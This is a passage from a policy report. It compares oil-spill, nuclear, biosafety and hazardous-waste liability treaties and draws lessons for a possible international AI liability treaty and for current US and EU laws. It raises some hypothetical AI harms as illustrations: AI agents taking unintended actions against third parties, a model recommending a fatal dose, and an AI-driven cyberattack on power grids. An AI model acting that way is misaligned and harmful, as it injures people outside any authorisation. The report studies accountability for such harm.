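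The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), the intergovernmental bodies that run the scheme, set out the current rules in their *Explanatory Note* (2025). When a tanker spills oil, the registered owner is strictly liable, with narrow defences for war, grave natural disaster, sabotage and badly maintained navigation lights. Victims cannot claim against the crew, the pilot, the charterer or the salvors, either under the treaty or outside it. The limit on the owner's liability rises with the size of the ship, from 4.51 million SDR (about $6 million) for a small tanker to 89.77 million SDR (about $119 million) for the largest. The limit does not apply if the owner caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result.

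Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil, which is heavy and slow to evaporate, must be insured for that liability and carry a certificate of insurance. Member states require the certificate when a tanker enters or leaves their ports, even if the ship flies the flag of a state outside the treaty. Victims can claim directly against the insurer. Most of the cover comes from a group of mutual insurers owned by shipowners, known as P&I clubs, which existed long before the treaty and insure about 90% of the world's tanker tonnage.

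The 1992 Fund pays for damage that the owner's money does not cover, including when the owner has a valid defence or cannot pay, up to a total of 203 million SDR (about $270 million) per incident. It does not cover acts of war. States can also join a Supplementary Fund, which raises the total to 750 million SDR (nearly $1 billion), though no spill has ever needed it.

The Princess Empress, a tanker of only 508 gross tons, sank off the Philippine island of Mindoro in February 2023. The treaty limited its owner's liability to about $6 million, and the 1992 Fund compensates victims above that limit. By the end of 2025, the Fund had paid 2.4 billion pesos, roughly $40 million, according to the IOPC Funds' annual report. The joint claims office had received 40,842 claims, mostly from the fishing sector, and 36,873 of them had received a payment. Even if the Basel Protocol had been in force, victims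 of the Probo Koala dumping would have had no comparable fund.

The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. They pay the Fund directly, so no parliament has to vote for the contribution. The levies set for 2024, the highest in more than a decade, total about four pence per tonne, so a firm receiving 200,000 tonnes would owe around £8,400. There was no levy in 2020. Companies in India received 17% of the oil counted in 2024, and those in Japan and South Korea about 10% each. Companies in 38 member states received none of it and pay nothing, but fishermen in those states have the same protection as fishermen in the others.

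Since 1978 the funds have paid £823 million across more than 150 incidents. The 1992 Fund had 122 member states in January 2026, according to IOPC Funds' *Status of the 1992 Fund Convention and the Supplementary Fund Protocol* (2026). The Solomon Islands deposited its accession in November 2025, which takes effect on 27 November 2026. Some of the biggest importers are not members. The United States has its own spill law and fund and attends only as an observer, and China has applied the Fund Convention only to Hong Kong.

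The system has weak points. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had not filed all their oil reports, and the Fund can delay paying a government's own claims if its reports or its companies' contributions are two years late. A bigger worry is the "dark fleet", ageing tankers that carry sanctioned oil, often with doubtful insurance. The Fund still pays victims when the shipowner can't, but that shifts the cost from shipowners to oil receivers. If uninsured tankers became common, the 1960s bargain to share costs between the two groups would start to break down.

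### The nuclear conventions

Governments wrote the nuclear liability treaties as much to make a nuclear industry possible as to protect accident victims. In the late 1950s, manufacturers were reluctant to supply reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only limited sums. The Paris Convention, mainly for western Europe, and the Vienna Convention, open to all states, solved this by making the plant operator strictly and exclusively liable. If a faulty valve causes a meltdown, victims claim against the operator, not the company that made the valve. The nuclear conventions concentrate liability much more than oil-spill law, which protects specified people connected to the shipowner, or the Basel Protocol, which allows fault claims against anybody.

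The operator must hold insurance or another guarantee, and public money can cover claims above that amount. Under the Paris Convention's revised rules, which took effect in 2022, the operator must cover at least €700 million. A companion treaty, the Brussels Supplementary Convention, adds up to €500 million from the state where the plant stands and €300 million from all its parties together, for a total of €1.5 billion. Under the separate Convention on Supplementary Compensation, the plant's state must guarantee the first 300 million SDR, and all parties contribute to a second layer, mostly in proportion to their nuclear capacity. Claims go to the courts of a single state, normally the one where the accident happened.

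Membership of the nuclear liability treaties is patchy. France, Germany and the United Kingdom belong to the Paris Convention, Russia and Ukraine to the Vienna Convention, and the United States, Japan, India and Canada to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation. By 2025, China, South Korea, Pakistan and South Africa had joined none of the three, although China and South Korea have two of the world's largest reactor fleets. A victim in one country may therefore have no treaty claim for an accident in a neighbouring country.

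No major accident has tested the nuclear liability treaties. The Soviet Union had not joined them when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to foreign victims. Japan had not joined them when the Fukushima plant melted down in 2011. Compensation for Fukushima has since passed ¥10 trillion, dozens of times the €1.5 billion available under the Paris and Brussels conventions. The treaties have attracted members, but it is doubtful that they would compensate victims adequately.

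### Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol covers damage to biodiversity from living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered crops. It needed 40 parties to enter into force, twice as many as the Basel Protocol, and did so in March 2018, less than eight years after its adoption.

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol entered into force because it requires much less of its members. Each state must empower an authority to identify the operator behind the damage, assess the harm, and order a response, such as containing the modified organism or restoring a habitat. If the operator doesn't act, the authority may do the work and recover the cost. The operator can be the developer, the permit holder, the importer or someone else, depending on national law. On civil liability, Article 12 lets states rely on their existing general law, so a farmer whose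 crop loses value is entitled only to what domestic law provides. The treaty sets no minimum compensation, creates no fund and doesn't require states to enforce foreign judgments.

Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur is therefore weak evidence that states will accept an international civil liability regime, and better evidence that they will accept a liability treaty that leaves most of their civil law unchanged. The Lugano replies suggest a reason, since Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom each pointed to parts of their own legal systems that the convention would have disturbed.

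### What separates the successes

The clearest difference between the treaties that gained members and those that did not is what a state gets by joining when its trading partners have not. An oil-importing country that joins the tanker treaties can demand insurance from every tanker that calls at its ports, and the Fund covers spills on its coast whatever the ship's flag. A country that joins the Basel Protocol gets insured exporters and enforceable judgments only if the exporting state joins too. Hungary likewise got nothing from the Kiev Protocol because Romania did not join. Port checks cannot be essential, since the nuclear conventions gained members without an equivalent, but the nuclear industry wanted those treaties.

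Successful liability treaties commonly have the support of those who pay under them. Shipowners got a limit on their liability, a single set of rules and a fund that shared the cost of compensation. Their trade body, the International Chamber of Shipping, still lobbies for such treaties, and its *Promoting Maritime Treaty Ratification* (2025) calls the 1992 oil conventions "highly successful". The countries whose companies pay most into the oil fund, such as India, Japan and Italy, also have long coastlines to protect. Under the Basel and Kiev protocols, by contrast, firms in one country pay for protection that goes mainly to another.

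The Lugano Convention doesn't fit this explanation. Much of the damage it covered would have been domestic, with polluter and victim in the same country, yet it has no parties. Its broad scope and the prospect of an EU alternative seem to have mattered more.

A disaster helped the oil regime, but disasters are neither necessary nor sufficient for a liability treaty to succeed. Only Hungary ratified the treaty prompted by the Baia Mare spill, and the dumping scandals of the 1980s did not bring the Basel Protocol into force. States adopted the first nuclear conventions before any large accident at a civilian power plant. Fukushima may have helped the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which entered into force in 2015 after Japan joined.

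The best evidence on industry concentration comes from comparing the shipping treaties. The oil and HNS treaties both make shipowners strictly liable, and they rely on the same insurers and the same kind of port check. The original oil fund took just under seven years to enter into force, and the HNS Convention will have taken more than 31. The Bunkers Convention, which has shipowner liability and insurance but no fund, took less than eight. So the delay probably came from the HNS fund, whose contributors are spread across thousands of products, while a few hundred oil companies and refiners can finance the oil fund. A fund may attract importing states, but it burdens governments that have to find and count the contributors. The comparison isn't perfect, because no chemical disaster at sea has been as famous as the Torrey Canyon oil spill.

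The effect of existing insurers is harder to judge. Every shipping treaty in the table could rely on the P&I clubs for insurance and also has port checks, so these cases don't show how much each contributed. Nuclear insurers formed national pools at about the time governments were drafting the first conventions, which suggests that a market can develop alongside a treaty if governments badly want the industry. The table also has fewer independent cases than treaties, perhaps half a dozen, because four treaties share one UN agency and one insurance market, and three share the nuclear industry. That is too few to rank five possible causes.

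### Influence without ratification

Defenders of treaties like the Basel Protocol can argue that an unratified text may still shape national law or later agreements. The 1996 HNS Convention provides some evidence for this. It never took effect, but the 2010 revision kept most of its design and will become binding in 2027.

Lugano's influence was more modest. Austria prepared to ratify it in 1994 and drafted a law that closely followed its rules, then postponed both. UNECE's working group studied the Convention's faults before negotiating the Kiev Protocol, which is narrower on several points that governments had complained about. It covers only cross-border damage, lists the hazardous activities, allows 15 years for claims instead of 30, and caps strict liability. Its rules on fault, insurance and foreign judgments closely resemble the Basel Protocol's.

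The International Law Commission, a UN body that develops international law, drew on all three treaties in the commentary to its non-binding 2006 principles on compensation for cross-border harm. The Kiev Protocol is not in force, and Austria shelved its draft. Apart from the HNS Convention, the treaties have mostly influenced texts that give victims no enforceable claim, and even the HNS fund will not pay for spills before 29 November 2027.

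## The Protocol as a warning for AI liability treaties

Direct citations of the Basel Protocol are hard to find in writing on AI governance, although it seems an obvious warning to anyone who wants a treaty on who pays when an AI system built in one country harms people in another. AI scholars more often use nuclear liability as a comparison, and they draw conclusions from it about liability treaties in general.

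### What AI writers take from liability treaties

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), by Tran of the London School of Economics, makes the most detailed comparison but does not mention the Protocol. The paper is concerned with victims who neither built nor bought the system that harmed them. In one example, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a model published by Meta, and the chatbot gives false health information. The local firm's liability is fairly clear, but whether Meta is also liable is unsettled.

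Tran looks to older industries for remedies. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators bought private insurance, at first for $50–65 million, and the federal government guaranteed compensation above that. The European nuclear conventions added money pooled from several states. Tran suggests considering the same layers for AI, with private insurers paying first, national funds next and governments jointly last.

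The other main model is vaccine compensation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Covax, which supplied vaccines to poorer countries, ran a scheme that paid people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, even where courts barely worked. Tran thinks no-fault payment could suit AI but doubts that taxpayers should guarantee it. Vaccination protects the public, while most AI developers are commercial firms, so a state guarantee could make taxpayers cover the losses while the firms keep the profits.

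Tran concludes that a workable regime would probably combine strict liability, pooled funds, channelling and risk-sharing between states, but does not propose a design. Tran also concludes that rivalry between the United States and China would make any such agreement hard to negotiate. Even friendlier governments took a long time to agree on nuclear liability. The Paris and Vienna conventions ran separately until the late 1980s, so victims in a member country of one had no automatic claim for an accident in a member country of the other.

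Tran also cites a November 2025 Financial Times article reporting that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on governments to make AI firms buy nuclear-style insurance. Governments could do this without a treaty. The United States passed an ordinary law requiring its reactor operators to carry insurance six years before the Vienna Convention existed.

Another proposal is closer to Basel's history. In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. States would first agree on broad aims and then add protocols with specific duties. Villalobos and Maas examine this two-step method for AI more generally in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024).

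The Basel Convention also left liability for later, and few of its members joined the resulting Protocol. A liability protocol to an AI convention could have the same problem, because joining a framework convention does not oblige a state to join its protocols. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer also followed a framework convention, but every UN member state joined it. It restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, which put states that stayed out at a disadvantage.

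### The warning, premise by premise

The warning can be put as a short argument:

1. States that host a risky industry avoid treaties that would make it liable.
2. A few such states host nearly all the leading AI developers.
3. An AI liability treaty would therefore lack the members that matter most.

The waste trade fits the claim about host states well, since no country has joined the Protocol while a member of the OECD. The nuclear industry is a counterexample, because France, Russia, Japan and the United States each have a large reactor fleet and belong to a nuclear liability convention. Most waste-importing states also stayed out of the Protocol, which further weakens the claim. A narrower version is more defensible: host states avoid a liability treaty when their firms would pay to protect foreigners and get nothing they want in return.

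AI developers do not seem to need anything from a treaty at present. Unlike the reactor manufacturers of the 1950s, they have sold their products around the world without protection from ruinous claims. If courts in many countries began awarding large, uncapped damages, AI companies might accept strict liability and compulsory insurance in exchange for a cap on their liability and a single set of rules, as shipowners did after the Torrey Canyon spill.

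A version of that trade is already under discussion in the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) contrasts ordinary liability, the "stick", with a "carrot" that gives companies immunity if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their systems. Immunity would protect developers much more than a financial limit on liability, and if Congress granted it, they would have even less reason to want a treaty.

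American treaty practice partly supports the narrower claim. The United States never joined the Basel Convention or the oil fund, but in 2008 it ratified the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for nuclear damage. That treaty let the United States keep its existing liability law and gave American reactor suppliers more protection when they sold abroad. An AI treaty with similar advantages might win American support. China is a harder case because it has not joined the nuclear liability conventions or, except for Hong Kong, the oil fund.

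The most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, so the claim that developers are concentrated is right about them. It is less accurate for the firms a victim might sue, because thousands of businesses in other countries build products on these models. A national court can reach a local business without a treaty, but that business may not be able to pay.

The concentration of AI developers could make a treaty easier to reach. A good liability treaty for waste needs dozens of exporting states, while an AI treaty could cover most leading developers with only two states. But those two are the rivals whose mistrust Tran describes, so the small number helps only if their relations improve.

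Even if both premises hold, the conclusion depends on what the treaty says. Suppose Ghana joins an AI treaty copied from the Basel Protocol and the United States does not. A hospital in Accra uses an American model that recommends a fatal dose, and a Ghanaian court orders the developer to pay the patient's family. American courts would have no treaty duty to enforce the judgment, although many American states enforce some foreign money judgments under their own statutes. No American official would have checked that the developer was insured. Unless the developer had assets in Ghana or another member state, the family's best chance of compensation would be a claim against the hospital.

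Suppose the treaty copied the oil conventions instead. Members would require an insurance certificate from any company selling access to a model in their territory, just as ports demand one from a tanker whatever its flag. The developer would need cover for Ghana even though its own government had stayed out of the treaty. Ghana alone might be too small a market for the threat of exclusion to work, but the European Union is not, and a group of smaller importers would have more leverage together. The scheme would still leave a large gap, because if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download the model and run it locally without buying access from a company that needs a certificate.

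The Protocol is therefore a strong warning against an AI liability treaty that protects victims only if the developer's home state joins, but a much weaker warning against one that lets importing states set conditions for entry to their markets.

### Where AI resembles hazardous waste

AI divides countries in much the way the waste trade did. A few countries earn most of the revenue from advanced models, while many others use them with little ability to inspect them. Tran expects the countries with the weakest oversight to be among the most exposed. But importing governments may have less bargaining power over AI than they had over waste, because turning away a leading model deprives their businesses of something they want, whereas turning away a shipload of toxic ash loses the country only a small fee.

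The problem of intermediaries who cannot pay, such as the waste brokers and the Abidjan contractor, also arises with AI. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that AI developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can neither test nor repair the underlying model. A treaty that passed strict liability down the chain at each handover, as the Protocol does, would have much the same effect.

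The group prefers strict liability for those who develop and release the most powerful systems, if the systems cause catastrophic harm. A model product liability bill for American states, also from the Future of Life Institute (2026), would treat developers as manufacturers and allow joint and several liability along the supply chain. It makes an exception where a third party has "substantially altered" the model, which developers would have good reason to invoke. Many business customers adjust a model with their own data, and a court would have to decide how much adjustment is substantial.

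Always making the developer the liable party also has a drawback. When governments drafted the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria objected that placing all liability on the plant operator would let other careless parties escape it. Tran expects the same dispute over AI. The Basel Protocol addressed this problem by adding fault-based liability for anyone, and an AI treaty could do the same.

Insurance could again become an obstacle or an excuse. Insurers at Lloyd's of London have begun to sell cover for losses from AI errors, such as a chatbot inventing facts. Victims of such errors are easy to identify and the sums are modest, so insurers can price the risk. A treaty would need insurance for rarer and larger harms. Tran warns that a compulsory minimum on the scale of the Paris Convention's €700 million could shut out countries with little capital or small insurance markets. Poorer waste-exporting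 countries faced a milder version of this problem under Annex B of the Protocol.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Several differences favour an AI treaty. One is that there are few leading developers, so contributors to a compensation fund would be easy to identify. This would make the fund far easier to run than the one for chemicals at sea, which has many scattered contributors. To match the nearly $1 billion available for the worst oil spills, ten developers would have to contribute an average of about $100 million each. They would probably argue over whether to divide the bill by revenue, computing power or something else.

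The Protocol's channelling of liability would be harder to apply to AI because it depends on a notification and a clear moment of handover. A model can serve customers in a hundred countries from one data centre without anyone handing it over, and it may change after release. An AI treaty would need a substitute for the notification, perhaps a register of powerful models with a named developer for each. This could work for hosted models but would be less reliable for the many altered copies of a published model.

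Causation is also likely to be harder to prove for AI than for waste, although waste cases are not easy. When Trafigura settled the London claim in 2009, the two sides said jointly that independent experts had been unable to link the Probo Koala's waste to any deaths or serious long-term injuries. With AI, the claimant may have to show that the model's output caused the harm, and that the output came from the developer's work and not from a later adjustment or a user's instructions. Even under strict liability, the claimant must still prove causation. The Future of Life Institute's complaint that victims "can't prove what they can't see" is therefore an argument for access to evidence as well as for strict liability.

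Evidence may sometimes be better for AI harms than for waste, because companies often keep records of what a system did and when, while nobody records which fumes a person breathed in. But the company holds those records, so a victim needs a court that can order their release. Records are also little help with slow harms, such as biased decisions or the spread of false beliefs, where many systems contribute and no single event can be identified.

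The largest difference may be the possible size of the loss. A cyberattack by an AI agent on power grids in several countries could cost far more than the €1.5 billion available under the Paris and Brussels nuclear conventions. If a developer worth $100 billion caused a loss of $1 trillion, victims could recover at most a tenth of that loss from the company. Liability would also do little to discourage the worst risks, because a bankrupt firm loses the same amount whether the damage is ten times its value or a hundred.

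Governments could cover the remainder, as they do for nuclear plants, but they would have to decide in advance how much to promise and to whom. Tran's objection to public subsidy is strongest here. For losses this large, rules that prevent the disaster matter more than a treaty that pays for the damage.

### National law, the EU and the Council of Europe

A liability treaty is only worth the trouble if it gives victims something that simpler measures do not. In early December 2026 the main alternatives stood as follows:

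| Measure | Status | What it offers victims |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Makes developers liable when models take unintended actions against third parties |
| CLAIM Act (US) | Draft, announced October 2026 | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Introduced September 2025 | Treats AI systems as products, so that people they harm can sue |
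| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | Adopted 2024; national laws due by 9 December 2026 | Strict liability for defective products, including software |
| AI Liability Directive (EU) | Withdrawn | Would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Opened for signature September 2024 | Remedies for human rights violations, through national law |

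The SAFE AI Act would matter most, since it would bind many of the leading developers in their home country. The sponsors' November outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) included civil penalties, which normally go to the government rather than to victims. The discussion draft includes what Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call an "ambitious liability regime". The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so in practice the sponsors will have to persuade the next one.

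Other American proposals concentrate on lawsuits. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which deals with harm caused by developers' AI agents. The AI LEAD Act has sponsors from both parties. A Republican sponsor compares AI to a defective toy car in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025). Congress has become more interested in AI liability, and in laws it can write without negotiating with China.

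American law may still do little for people in other countries. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, Indian victims sued the American company Union Carbide in New York, and in 1986 a federal judge dismissed the case because India was the more suitable place to hear it. American courts could also dismiss claims by foreign victims of an American AI system. A treaty could guarantee these victims a court and an enforceable judgment, but of the treaty's benefits, this one gives the United States the least reason to join.

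The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive partly avoids this problem by allowing a person injured by a defective product from outside the EU to sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. An Italian patient could therefore have someone to sue in Europe even if no American court would help. Judges may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It does not compensate businesses or purely financial losses, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

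The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have gone further on fault by helping claimants obtain evidence and letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission abandoned it in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament. The directive's failure is a bad sign for a global treaty, because EU members could not agree on it even though they share a court and a single market and can pass such laws by majority vote. They did agree to update a product liability law from 1985, which suggests that states accept changes to familiar rules more readily than new rules.

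The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), although it binds only states that ratify it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The United States signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened, according to R Street Institute's *Five Promising Cybersecurity Measures from the First Ever International AI Treaty*. Like the 13 signatures on the Basel Protocol, that signature is a poor guide to ratification.

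Even if every signatory ratified the convention, it would not work as a liability treaty. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, but only as far as a state's existing international obligations require them and its own legal system allows. The convention names no liable party and contains no compulsory insurance, compensation fund or duty to enforce foreign judgments. It also imposes no duty specific to general-purpose AI on the eight countries in the mapping study that negotiated or signed it. Like the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur protocol, it requires little change to national civil law. That makes it easier to join, but it leaves the family in Accra with whatever claim Ghanaian law already gave them.
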